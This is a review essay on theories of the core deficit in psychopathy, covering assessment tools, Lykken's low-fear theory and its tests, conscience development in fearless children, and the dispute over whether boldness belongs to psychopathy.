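# Theories of the core deficit in psychopathy and the social drive each treats as essential

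## What psychopathy is and what a theory of its core must explain

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive antisocial conduct, and it comes in degrees. *Psychopathy* (De Brito, Forth and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates that about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners have it to a marked degree. These people do a disproportionate amount of harm. In a British survey cited in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026), they were 0.7% of the population and accounted for 17.5% of the violent incidents over five years. The DSM, the standard American psychiatric manual, has no separate diagnosis for psychopathy. It includes antisocial personality disorder, which is based mainly on conduct, and many people who meet the criteria for that diagnosis do not have strong psychopathic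 traits.

For two centuries, researchers have puzzled over how moral indifference can exist alongside a working intellect. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* recounts that the French physician Philippe Pinel already thought this pairing fundamental. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern understanding of psychopathy, believed his patients were more intelligent than average. Later testing did not support that belief, but the pairing still needs explaining.

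Martin is an invented example who combines the traits that clinicians rate in psychopathy. He is thirty-six and in prison for the third time. He waited two weeks for an evening when a man who owed him money would be alone, then broke the man's arm, expecting other debtors to hear of it. A month later he hit a stranger in a bar over a spilled drink. He is good company in an interview. He can explain why both assaults were wrong and what the victims' families must have felt, but none of it seems to trouble him, and he apologizes as casually as he would for being late. He has twice lost parole by breaking a condition he could recite. His score on an intelligence test is average.

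### Ratings, questionnaires and the people who fill them in

Most research on psychopathy in offenders uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed from a checklist he published in 1980. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case records and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present), for a total between 0 and 40. The scale is continuous, and the threshold for calling someone psychopathic is a convention. It is usually 30, though *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* notes that Scandinavian studies have used 25.

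The items fall into two main clusters. Factor 1 covers the interpersonal and affective traits: glibness, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy and refusal of responsibility. Factor 2 covers the impulsive and antisocial traits, such as proneness to boredom, irresponsibility, poor control of behavior and early behavior problems. *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders* gives the ranges as 0 to 16 for Factor 1 and 0 to 20 for Factor 2, which leaves 4 points for items outside both. Someone who scores all 24 points outside Factor 1 therefore needs only 6 of its 16 points to reach 30. A "psychopathic group" in an experiment can therefore include people who are only moderately callous, and a result based on total scores may have little to do with callousness.

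Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires. The common ones are the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, which divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Questionnaires are cheap and need no criminal record, but they rely on self-descriptions from people who may lie fluently, and they define psychopathy differently. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* reports that total scores on different questionnaires correlate with each other anywhere from 0.19 to 0.79, and with PCL-R totals from 0.29 to 0.44. Agreement is worst on the Factor 1 traits, which matter most for a theory of callousness. Some of the work the review cites finds that questionnaire measures of these traits share less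 than 3% of their variance with clinical ratings of them.

The review compared how the two kinds of instrument relate to emotion, using usable data from eight studies that had given both to the same people. Neither kind of score predicted performance on emotional tasks. For total psychopathy, the pooled correlation was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.09). Eight studies that mix face recognition, gambling and fear conditioning cannot settle much, and they may not represent the wider literature. Still, a theory based on dulled emotion needs evidence that emotion is dulled in psychopathy.

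The choice of participants matters as well as the choice of instrument. Prisoners have been caught, and many have histories of drug use or other psychiatric disorders that affect performance on the same tasks. University students have been through years of selection for self-control, and few have extreme psychopathy scores. Because offenders usually get the PCL-R and students a questionnaire, a difference between findings in the two groups can come from the participants or the instrument. For this reason, Burghart, Schmidt and Mier (2024), in *Executive functions in psychopathy*, could not test the effect of the instrument separately.

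*Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (Eisenbarth, Patrick, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ishikawa and colleagues compared convicted and never-convicted men with high scores on the same instrument, the PCL-R, all recruited from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles. The convicted men showed a reduced heart-rate response to stress and did poorly on a card-sorting test of mental flexibility. The unconvicted men showed a heightened response and did better on the test than the non-psychopathic controls. If that result is sound, some of what prison studies attribute to psychopathy is instead characteristic of the psychopathic men who get caught.

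Studies of adults also start too late to show what went wrong first, so researchers study callous-unemotional traits (a lack of guilt, empathy and concern) in children and adolescents. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* reports that clinicians can identify these traits reliably and that the traits are fairly stable across life. In *Reconstructing child psychopathy*, from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health (ACAMH), the psychologist Randall Salekin objects that attention to these traits alone under-represents psychopathy as a whole. He is right, but the narrow focus is useful for studying how concern for others fails, as long as no one treats a finding about callous children as a finding about grandiose or impulsive adults.

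### Three laboratory measures

Much of the evidence comes from a few procedures. One is Hare's countdown task, in which participants know that a shock will arrive when the count ends. Electrodes on the palm or fingers measure skin conductance, which rises with physiological arousal (the body's general activation) because sweat glands there become more active. Most people's skin conductance climbs as the shock nears. James Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, summarises several studies in which psychopathic offenders showed smaller rises that began much closer to the shock. A rise does not necessarily indicate fear, because excitement also increases skin conductance.

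The startle reflex can show whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant, as well as how intense it is. A sudden burst of noise makes people blink, and electrodes below the eye record how hard. Most people blink harder while looking at a threatening picture and more softly while looking at a pleasant one. Offenders with very high Factor 1 scores do not blink harder at unpleasant pictures, a result that Eisenbarth and colleagues call consistent.

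Passive avoidance means learning to withhold a response that has been punished. In a typical task, numbers or shapes appear one at a time. Pressing a button wins points for some of them and loses points for others, and the participant has to learn by trial and error which to leave alone. Pressing for a losing item is a commission error, and failing to press for a winning one is an omission error. Researchers usually report commission errors, which are ambiguous. A person may make many of them because losses hardly bother them, because the prospect of winning is hard to resist, or because they focus on the reward and don't attend to the penalty. Rival theories of psychopathy have developed from each of these explanations.

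### The facts to be covered

A theory must first explain Martin's callousness. He understands the situation and describes the harm correctly, but is unmoved by it. The theory therefore needs a fault that leaves this knowledge intact but stops it from moving him.

He also commits two kinds of violence. Psychologists call aggression instrumental when it serves a goal, like the broken arm, and reactive when it answers a provocation, like the blow in the bar. *The dark side of mental toughness* notes in passing that people high in psychopathy use both. A theory of weak impulse control can easily explain the blow in the bar, but it has difficulty explaining the two weeks he waited.

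On some tasks, people with psychopathy learn less from punishment than others do. Blair describes their impairment in passive avoidance as marked, but other results are less clear. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* compared non-offenders with violent offenders who had antisocial personality disorder, some with psychopathy and some without. Both offender groups tended to make more commission errors than non-offenders, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = .06), and the trend was not specific to psychopathy. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, tested 43 students in one experiment and 55 in another and found no difference in performance. A difference appeared only when they fitted a mathematical model of learning to the students' choices. Students with strong psychopathic traits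 adjusted more slowly to outcomes that were better than expected when losses were at stake.

Affective and interpersonal traits, both part of Factor 1, may even be linked to different learning problems. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*, a news report on Atanassova's work, links affective traits to a weaker effect of punishment and largely normal learning from reward, and interpersonal traits to a weaker effect of reward. If the result replicates, averaging over Factor 1 could hide two opposite patterns.

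As for reasoning, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) pooled 105 correlations from 27,094 people in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, conduct problems* and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, which is close to zero. Burghart and colleagues pooled 50 studies of executive functions, the mental skills of inhibiting a response, planning, switching between tasks and holding things in mind. Across 5,694 people, they found an overall deficit of d = −0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The deficit in planning was larger, at d = −0.50, but small studies with large effects had probably inflated that figure.

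Burghart and colleagues attribute the deficit to the antisocial side of psychopathy, which came out at −0.25, compared with −0.06 for the interpersonal and affective side. That contrast depends partly on questionnaires that count boldness as a psychopathic trait. On scales built like the PCL-R, the two sides were much closer, at −0.23 and −0.18. It is safer to conclude that reasoning is largely intact on both sides. The analysis also left out every task with rewards or punishments, and Martin's parole record suggests that the trouble may begin when there is something to gain or lose.

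### What "core deficit" can mean

A researcher who names the core deficit in psychopathy may mean its earliest cause, the fault that best explains its symptoms, or the feature that best identifies who has it. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. In scurvy, for example, the earliest cause is a diet without vitamin C. The fault that best explains the symptoms is the body's failure to build sound collagen, which leads to bleeding gums, loose teeth and unhealed wounds. A ship's surgeon would identify cases by looking at the gums.

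A claim about the earliest cause of psychopathy needs evidence from before the traits appear. Blair proposes early dysfunction of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps people learn what is dangerous or bad. Eisenbarth and colleagues argue more broadly that psychopathy is a disorder of brain development. They cite one study in which adults with strong psychopathic traits at 28 had been less fearful and more disinhibited at age 3, and another of 283 children in which unusual connectivity between brain networks at birth predicted callous-unemotional traits three years later. Both findings are correlations over time, so the early sign could be a cause or could only accompany the real cause.

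To claim that one fault best explains psychopathy is to claim that the callousness, the planned violence and the failures to learn from punishment all follow from it. The claim could be true even if the fault itself had several causes, some genetic and some not.

A claim about the best marker of psychopathy concerns only which trait best distinguishes it from similar conditions. Boldness is a candidate because Burghart and colleagues treat it as the trait that separates psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder. But many bold people are kind, and a trait can distinguish psychopathy very well without explaining why people with it are callous.

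### Drives, desires and the question

For each theory, the question is which component of human social motivation would, if weakened, remove concern for others. This is close to asking what best explains psychopathy, but narrower, because the component need not account for charm or boredom. A component is essential here if, without it, ordinary concern for others either does not develop or does not govern what the person does.

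Steven Byrnes, who is trying to reverse-engineer human social drives, defines terms for motivation in *Social drives 1* that help in comparing theories on that point. A reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what happens as good or bad and so shapes what the system comes to want. An innate drive is a built-in source of such scores, such as those that count pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. A desire develops when a thought or situation regularly comes just before a reward, so that it starts to seem good in itself and the person wants it. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is a signal in the mouse's brain, not the cheese, and the mouse's wish for cheese is a desire. Byrnes adds that desires last only while they continue to predict reward, so on his view a wish for other people's welfare would fade if no innate drive sustained it.

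The same question has practical importance for designers of a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn as the human brain does. They would have to write its reward function, and a system that reasons well but lacks the essential social drive might treat people much as Martin does. Byrnes pursues his programme partly because he hopes it will yield tools to prevent that outcome.

Few psychologists who study psychopathy use these terms, so translating their theories into them takes some interpretation. But the terms distinguish faults that look identical from outside. Martin's indifference could mean that other people's suffering never registered as bad for him, at any age. It could mean that it did register, but he failed to learn from it which of his own actions to avoid. Or he may have learned this, and have a real but modest wish not to hurt people that escapes his attention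 whenever he is after something.

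## Low fear: learning conscience from punishment

In the 1950s, the American psychologist David Lykken proposed the oldest experimental theory of psychopathy. He attributed psychopaths' callousness to too little fear, a fault that does not involve other people. Cleckley had already noticed that his patients did not seem nervous, and *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* quotes him calling the typical psychopath "incapable of anxiety". Lykken developed this clinical impression into an explanation of how children acquire a conscience and why some do not.

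### From a scolding to a conscience

Suppose a four-year-old hits her brother, and her father frightens her by shouting at her. Because the fright comes straight after the blow, she begins to associate the two, and the next time she raises her hand she feels a little of the fear before anyone has shouted. Lowering her hand brings relief, so she learns to lower it. After enough repetitions, the thought of hitting makes her uneasy, and she holds back even when no adult is in the room. On Lykken's theory, conscience consists largely of this unease.

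The girl has learned in two ways. The first is fear conditioning, in which a harmless event becomes frightening because it regularly comes before something unpleasant. The second is passive avoidance, in which that fear gives her a reason to withhold the act. A boy with weak fear can hear the same shouting, understand it, and predict that hitting will bring more of it. But he feels almost nothing when he raises his hand, so only calculation can stop him, which fails whenever he expects to get away with it. Martin, who could recite the parole conditions he broke, fits this description.

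This theory treats a general sensitivity to threat as essential, the same sensitivity that keeps a child away from a hot stove. In Byrnes's terms, this sensitivity is an innate drive but not a social one, since the father's shouting matters only because it is frightening. The child learns the desire not to hit people through this drive. Lykken's theory needs no special mechanism for morality, but it explains restraint much more directly than concern for others. The girl may learn not to hit her brother without learning to care how he feels, and a fear of hitting him would not lead her to comfort him when he falls off a swing.

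### The buzzer, the maze and the questionnaire

Lykken (1957) predicted that people with this defect would be slow to learn to fear a signal that comes before pain, would show little anxiety in situations that make most people anxious, and would be poor at learning to avoid punishment when that learning depends on fear alone. He designed a test for each prediction.

To find suitable people, Lykken gave psychologists at several institutions a list of 14 criteria from Cleckley's book, and they compared it with inmates already diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Lykken called the inmates who fitted best primary sociopaths ("sociopath" was then a common word for psychopath). Inmates with the same diagnosis who fitted less well formed a group of neurotic sociopaths, and people from outside the institutions served as controls. Both groups of inmates had a history of antisocial conduct and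 were locked up, so a difference between them could not simply be an effect of imprisonment.

In the conditioning test, a buzzer sounded before an electric shock, and Lykken recorded the electrical activity of the participants' skin. Most people soon start to sweat at the buzzer. The primary sociopaths reacted to it less than the controls did.

The psychologist Don Fowles describes Lykken's avoidance test in *SPR Award, 1998*, the Society for Psychophysiological Research's citation for Lykken's career. Lykken used parts from a pinball machine to build a "mental maze" with 20 steps. Each step had four choices. One was correct and led to the next step. The other three were errors, and one of them also delivered a shock. Participants were told only to find the way through. They didn't have to avoid the shocks to succeed, but they could learn to avoid them even while still making other errors.

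Unlike an ordinary test of learning, this arrangement separates ability and effort from the effect of pain. How quickly people found the correct route reflected their ability and effort, while their share of shocked errors showed whether the pain was shaping their choices. The psychopathic inmates found the route as quickly as the controls but avoided the shocks less well. Neither low intelligence nor boredom easily explains that pattern.

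Lykken wrote his own questionnaire because he thought the existing anxiety scales measured how much people worry and how easily they become upset, rather than fear. His items offered a choice between something frightening or embarrassing and something tedious, such as a long chore. The primary sociopaths scored as less anxious than the controls. According to Fowles, scores on the questionnaire were also more closely related to weak conditioning than scores on the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, the popular test at the time. Later personality research found that a tendency to hold back from danger was uncorrelated with a tendency to feel stressed and alienated, so a person can often feel stressed and still be fearless in Lykken's sense.

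All three results came out as the theory predicted, but the groups were small. Both the conditioning test and the maze also used electric shock, so psychopaths might have been insensitive only to shocks rather than to punishment in general. In 1970 the psychologist Frank Schmauk ran a modified version of the maze with different penalties. *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* recounts that the psychopaths avoided errors less well than controls when errors brought a shock, but not when errors cost them money. Schmauk also recorded skin conductance. It rose unusually little in low-anxiety psychopaths before a choice that might bring a shock or lead the experimenter to say "wrong", but they showed no such deficit when they stood to lose money.

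A defender of Lykken can reasonably say that losing money is annoying rather than frightening, so the theory never predicted a deficit there. But the result with "wrong" suggests another explanation. The men responded normally to losing money, which they cared about, and they may not have cared what the experimenter thought of them, in which case part of the deficit is social. Later experiments did find poor learning from monetary penalties when the task also offered rewards, and response modulation theory grew out of those experiments.

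### Waiting, blinking and looking at faces

Hare's countdown task tests the anticipation of pain without requiring learning. Verona, Patrick and colleagues reviewed this work in 2004, from Lykken's study through Hare's experiments of 1965, 1970 and 1978. They described a reduced skin-conductance response to signals of shock or loud noise as a consistent finding in psychopathic people. Heart-rate findings were less consistent. In some studies, psychopathic prisoners' palms stayed dry, but their hearts sped up more than other prisoners' did.

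If these men simply had weak fear, both measures should have stayed flat. Their racing hearts suggest that they were doing something about the coming shock, perhaps bracing for it or tuning it out. Lykken studied an ability like this, which he called preception. Most people react less to a shock when a tone has warned them of it, and some benefit from the warning much more than others. According to Fowles's citation, psychopaths appear to be good at this. A small rise in skin conductance during the countdown could therefore come from skill at blunting a predictable shock. This may not matter much for Lykken's theory, because a child who can blunt a scolding he sees coming will not learn much from it either.

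Startle is harder to explain as coping, because people have little control over a blink. In *Emotion in the criminal psychopath* (1993), Christopher Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang showed pictures to 54 imprisoned sexual offenders and startled them with bursts of noise. The men with low psychopathy scores blinked harder during unpleasant pictures than during neutral ones, as people usually do. The psychopathic men blinked less hard during the unpleasant pictures. Yet they rated the pictures much as the other men did, so they recognized that the pictures were unpleasant, but their bodies did not prepare for defense.

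Niels Birbaumer and colleagues found a similar split between knowing that pain is coming and fearing it in 2005, when they scanned the brains of ten psychopathic offenders and ten healthy men during fear conditioning. The men saw faces on a screen, one of which was followed by painful pressure. The healthy men began to sweat at that face and to dislike it, and activity rose in the amygdala and connected regions. The psychopathic men showed none of these changes, although they could tell the researchers which face predicted the pain.

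The study was very small, with ten men in each group, and later scans have not settled the question. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013), again including Birbaumer, used faces and electric shock to condition 14 violent offenders with high psychopathy scores. Higher Factor 1 scores were associated with weaker skin responses, but not significantly. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* reports the opposite of Birbaumer's amygdala result. The researchers separated psychopaths with low anxiety from those with high anxiety, and the low-anxiety group, where Lykken's theory should apply best, showed normal fear responses. The amygdala findings are too inconsistent to support the theory, though the skin conductance and startle results have been more reliable.

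Some psychopathic people may enjoy being afraid, a possibility that Lykken's theory does not allow for. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* links such traits to a readiness to approach frightening material and to find it enjoyable. Threat would then register in these people but fail to work as a punishment. Weak fear and enjoyable fear would both keep a person from learning from a scolding, but only enjoyable fear would give them a reason to seek danger.

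### What the pooled studies support

By this time researchers were using "fear" to mean sweaty palms, a hard blink, an answer on a questionnaire or a conscious feeling. In *Parsing fear* (2016), Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Berend Bulten and Inti Brazil separated the automatic detection of threat, and the body's response to it, from the experience of being afraid. They pooled the available studies and found evidence that psychopathic people have a deficit in the automatic part, but much weaker evidence that they feel less fear.

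This helps make Lykken's theory more precise. The theory requires that faint, early signs of trouble, such as a father's tone of voice or the memory of last week's punishment, fail to alarm Martin enough to interrupt what he is doing. Weak threat detection would be enough to cause that. Psychopaths could still feel terror when danger is obvious, and Martin might be as frightened as anyone with a gun to his head.

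Hoppenbrouwers and his co-authors found no significant difference between the two PCL-R factors, but they combined offenders with students and other volunteers who filled in questionnaires. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) included only studies of male offenders with clinical ratings, physiological measures of the response to threat, and separate results for the factors. Across 12 studies and 1,112 men, higher Factor 1 scores went with weaker responses (r = −0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.17). The association was negative in every study and significant in nine of them. Factor 2 scores had almost no correlation with threat responses across nine studies and 801 men (r = −0.005, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.09). The total score was not significantly related to threat responses either (r = −0.05).

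These figures explain some of the disappointing results elsewhere. *An analysis of conscious fear and automatic threat response in psychopathy*, a thesis from the University of Alabama, measured felt fear and bodily responses in 64 men and women in a county jail. It found almost no relation between either measure and total psychopathy scores. If only Factor 1 goes with weak responses to threat, a study of total scores can easily miss the link.

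Kozhuharova and colleagues conclude that their results do not fit easily with low fear as the core of the whole disorder. They prefer a model in which callous and antisocial traits develop separately. In Lykken's theory, weak fear leads to a failure to hold back from forbidden acts, so it should go with a long record of such acts, which is largely what Factor 2 measures. Instead it goes with shallow emotion, manipulation and lack of remorse, which his theory explains less well.

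A defender of the theory could reply that every man in these studies had a conviction. Since all of them had failed to restrain themselves at some point, the remaining differences in Factor 2 might depend on other things, such as drug use or a violent neighborhood. This reply is plausible, and only studies outside prison could test it. But it does not explain how weak fear would lead to a lack of concern.

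The correlation of −0.22 means that Factor 1 scores and threat responses share about 5% of their variance. Startle blinks and skin conductance are noisy measures, so the true relation may be stronger, but on this evidence many callous men must have ordinary responses to threat. Kozhuharova and colleagues found no sign that journals had favored positive results, but they had no unpublished data, and a check based on 12 studies has little power. Besides startle and skin conductance, they pooled heart rate and several kinds of brain wave, some of which may reflect attention rather than fear. Some of the fear-conditioning experiments came from researchers who argue that attention is the real cause of the deficit.

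The main problem is that nearly all of this evidence concerns adults, while the theory is about children. The study that found low fear at age 3 in people with strong psychopathic traits at 28 supports the theory, but there is otherwise little evidence from childhood. *Skin Conductance Responses to a Discrete Threat in Virtual Reality* calls the relationship in children "somewhat unresolved", and *Examining the Association between Psychopathic Traits and Fearlessness*, a study of boys in maximum-security custody, says there is limited evidence that fearlessness is a core feature of psychopathy.

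### Fearless and kind

Many people with little fear are kind, and some join mountain rescue teams or defuse bombs for a living. This is hard to explain if people learn conscience through fear of punishment, because those with little fear should then have hardly any conscience.

Questionnaire data point the same way. Levenson (1995) found that primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative pattern, was unrelated to thrill and adventure seeking. In a statistical model that controlled for psychopathic traits, disinhibition and sex, people who liked thrills reported less antisocial conduct. Levenson concluded that no single system of inhibition governs both risk-taking and antisocial behavior. These findings do not refute Lykken, because a taste for parachuting is not the same as weak fear conditioning, but they do show that being bold about physical danger need not make people careless of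 others. Whether fearlessness belongs to psychopathy at all is a separate dispute, centered on the trait of boldness.

Lykken answered this objection by arguing that the same fearless temperament can produce a hero or a psychopath, depending largely on the parents. He called the two "twigs from the same branch" (quoted in Intropsych's *antisocial personality*). Punishment does not work on a child who does not mind it. The parent shouts louder and the child fights back, and if the parent then gives up, the child learns that fighting back works. A more skillful parent relies on affection, praise and the child's pride in doing well. Lykken cared so much about this that he spent his later years campaigning on parental competence.

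The answer is plausible, but the Intropsych textbook notes that Lykken had little data on parenting. It also mentions a small number of identical twin pairs in which only one twin had an antisocial diagnosis. Because identical twins share their genes, these pairs show that inherited temperament alone does not determine the outcome, but they do not show that parents made the difference, especially since most twins grow up with the same parents.

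### Conscience by another route

The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska collected the kind of data that Lykken lacked. In *Multiple pathways to conscience for children with different temperaments* (1997), she followed children from toddlerhood to age five. She observed how fearful the toddlers were, how their mothers disciplined them, and how secure and responsive the relationship was. Later she tested the children's consciences by seeing whether they kept a rule when nobody was watching, whether they cheated at games that were almost impossible to win honestly, and how they responded to stories about moral dilemmas.

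Different factors predicted conscience in fearful and fearless children. Fearful children tended to have a stronger conscience when their mothers disciplined them gently, making little use of their power. This fits Lykken's mechanism, but suggests that a little fear teaches better than a lot. Gentle discipline made no such difference among the fearless children, presumably because it did not worry them. The fearless children who developed a strong conscience tended to be securely attached to mothers who responded warmly to them.

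In *Temperament as a moderator of pathways to conscience in children* (2000), Fowles and Kochanska then tested the idea by dividing the children by skin conductance, the kind of measure Lykken had used, instead of by observed fearfulness. They found much the same pattern. Discipline mattered for the children who reacted strongly, and attachment mattered for those who reacted weakly.

These are correlations in samples of about a hundred ordinary families, split into smaller groups, and the children's fearlessness was within the normal range. An easygoing child may also bring out warmth in his mother, or the two may share genes that make both of them agreeable. Obeying a rule about forbidden toys is also not the same as caring about someone who is hurt. Still, Kochanska had predicted the difference between the groups, and Lykken's reply depends on it.

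The reply works, but it undermines Lykken's theory. If a fearless child can acquire a conscience through a warm relationship, then sensitivity to threat supports only one route to conscience and is not essential. The other route requires the child to care about the relationship, perhaps because he enjoys being close to his mother, wants her approval, or feels uncomfortable when she is upset. Kochanska's studies do not show which of these motives is responsible, but all of them are social.

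Weak fear is therefore better understood as a risk factor. It leaves a child dependent on his relationship with his parents, so harsh or neglectful parenting harms him more than it would harm his timid sister. Fearlessness and a brutal home might together be enough to explain Martin. But if his parents were affectionate and patient, we would still need to explain why their affection influenced him so little.

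## Boldness: whether fearlessness belongs to psychopathy

Psychologists later wrote questionnaires to measure the fearless temperament that Lykken saw in both heroes and psychopaths. Results from thousands of people started a dispute over whether fearlessness is part of psychopathy or only a trait that some psychopaths happen to have.

### From a temperament to a scale

In 1996 Scott Lilienfeld and a colleague published the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. They drew its 187 items from many descriptions of psychopathy, not just Hare's, and arranged them in eight scales. Seven tend to fall into two groups. Fearless Dominance combines fearlessness with social influence and immunity to stress. Self-Centered Impulsivity combines poor planning, rebelliousness, a tendency to blame others and a willingness to exploit them. The eighth scale, Coldheartedness, measures lack of guilt and sentiment.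 Many studies leave it out because it fits neither group, although it comes closest to describing what is wrong with Martin.

Christopher Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger proposed the triarchic model in 2009, which divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Bold people stay calm under threat, recover quickly from stress, are confident with others and tolerate danger. Meanness is a lack of empathy and close attachments, with a readiness to exploit others. Disinhibition is weak self-restraint. Boldness is nearly the same trait as Fearless Dominance. In *Examining hypothesized interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing problems*, Weiss, Crowe and colleagues (2021) put the correlation between scales for the two at about 0.8 to 0.9 and use the names interchangeably.

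The model attributes boldness to a brain system for defense that reacts weakly to threat, which is essentially Lykken's idea. But it attributes meanness to a weak capacity for affiliation, and disinhibition to poor regulation by the frontal parts of the brain. Bertoldi, Patrick and colleagues (2025) explain in *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task* that, on this view, fearlessness contributes to meanness but is not central to it. Lykken's successors therefore kept fearlessness in psychopathy but gave up most of his explanation of callousness.

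### The case against boldness

The main challenge came from Miller and Lynam's (2011) *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, which pooled 61 samples of students, prisoners, patients and other volunteers and compared the two groups of scales. The table gives some of the average correlations.

| Correlation with | Fearless Dominance | Self-Centered Impulsivity |
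|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behavior | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Aggression | −0.04 | 0.42 |
| Substance use | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Total score on other psychopathy measures | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Empathy | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| Anxiety | −0.35 | 0.25 |

Boldness is almost unrelated to aggression and only weakly related to empathy, but it is more closely related to happiness. Bold people tend to be calm, sociable and cheerful, which Miller and Lynam call stable extraversion. They accept that some psychopaths have this combination of traits, but see no reason to count it as a symptom. The encyclopedia entry *Fearless Dominance* (2016) links boldness to other things that would be unexpected in a disorder: everyday acts of heroism, historians' ratings of American presidents as leaders, and work as a lifeguard or police officer.

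Cleckley's phrase "the mask of sanity" seems to support including boldness in psychopathy, because he thought psychopaths looked healthy. Miller and Lynam reply that he also thought there was severe disturbance behind the mask. Charm and calm can mask a disturbance only in someone who has one, and people who score high on Fearless Dominance are barely more likely than others to score high on Self-Centered Impulsivity (r = 0.05).

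They also use these results to argue against Lykken. If fearless children are harder to socialize, as he believed, fearless people should on average behave worse than others, even if some become heroes. He also thought that a fearless child with ordinary parents might develop every feature on Cleckley's list. But Fearless Dominance is only slightly related to antisocial conduct and hardly related to the rest of the pattern.

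Another of their objections weakens that argument. Fearless Dominance seems to measure freedom from anxiety, sadness and anger as much as fearlessness in Lykken's narrower sense. Its correlation with constraint, a broad trait whose measure draws partly on Lykken's own questionnaire, is only −0.17. In the offenders whom Weiss and colleagues studied, the Fearlessness scale, the closest to his theory, was associated as much with Self-Centered Impulsivity as with Fearless Dominance. If the combined score mostly reflects calm and charm, people who score high on it may not be especially antisocial even if people who are slow to learn fear are.

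The same difficulty affects studies of adolescents. *Examining the Association between Psychopathic Traits and Fearlessness* notes that researchers adapted fearlessness items for young people by replacing extreme risks, such as flying an airplane, with ordinary ones, such as riding a bicycle downhill. It suggests that some apparent links between youth psychopathy and fearlessness are really links with disinhibition.

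### The reply

Lilienfeld defended his scale in 2012 with Patrick, Benning and colleagues, in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*. They start by comparing psychopathy with hypomania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy, to argue that a disorder can have a part that is pleasant or useful by itself. In one hypomania questionnaire, a group of items about triumph over fear is associated with greater well-being, yet few people would conclude that elation has no place in hypomania.

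Researchers who include boldness in psychopathy think of the condition as a combination of traits. Neither boldness nor impulsivity alone makes a person psychopathic, but boldness together with meanness, disinhibition or both produces the condition that clinicians recognize. These researchers can show that clinicians have long recognized it. Cleckley wrote that the typical psychopath seems to be "a well-adjusted, happy person", and Hare described psychopaths as witty, likable and charming. Patrick and colleagues argue that without boldness, psychopathy becomes hard to tell from antisocial personality disorder.

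They also dispute the claim that boldness is unrelated to other measures of psychopathy. Across five studies with 1,274 participants, Fearless Dominance correlated at 0.53 with the interpersonal and affective part of an earlier version of the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale. Its correlations with Factor 1 of the PCL-R range from 0.20 to 0.45, mostly near the bottom of that range. The correlations differ at least partly because some instruments contain more items about boldness than others, so they cannot show whether such items belong in a measure of psychopathy. Patrick and colleagues similarly object that opponents who define psychopathy as maladaptive will inevitably find that an adaptive trait is not part of it.

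Much of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "psychopathy", and Patrick and colleagues concede that there may be some merit in saying that neither side is right. Their physiological evidence bears on a separate question, which is what causes callousness. Miller and Lynam had averaged three studies of startle during threat and found a negligible correlation with Fearless Dominance (−0.05). Patrick and colleagues added three more studies and found a correlation of −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.09). In another experiment, bolder men's skin conductance rose less while they waited for a blast of noise (r = −0.22).

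These correlations are small, but they make it harder to defend Lykken's theory by claiming that the scale has nothing to do with fear. The better Fearless Dominance measures weak fear, the more its near-zero correlation with empathy counts against weak fear as a cause of callousness.

### Does boldness make other traits worse?

If psychopathy is a combination in the strong sense, boldness should do more harm in people who are already selfish and impulsive. A reckless man who worries about getting hurt may stay out of a fight that a fearless one would start. In statistical terms, boldness should interact with selfishness and impulsivity, with its effect growing as they increase.

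Earlier tests of this idea gave mixed and mostly negative results. A few studies found that, in people high in Self-Centered Impulsivity, boldness was associated with predatory aggression, sexually predatory attitudes or failure in treatment. Others found no interaction between the two traits. Weiss and colleagues then ran a much larger test. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam were all coauthors, so neither side of the debate could easily dismiss it as the other's work.

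Researchers analyzed data from 1,701 offenders in prisons and drug treatment programs. They measured antisocial behavior and substance use with questionnaires and interviews, and checked arrest records for 1,087 people over an average of slightly more than two years. Self-Centered Impulsivity correlated strongly with antisocial behavior, at 0.64. Fearless Dominance, the measure of boldness, correlated at −0.08 with antisocial behavior and −0.19 with substance use. The two traits did not interact significantly in predicting any of the four outcomes, although simulations suggested that the study had about a 96% chance of detecting even a fairly small interaction. The researchers also tested whether boldness becomes harmful only at extreme levels, and found no sign that it does.

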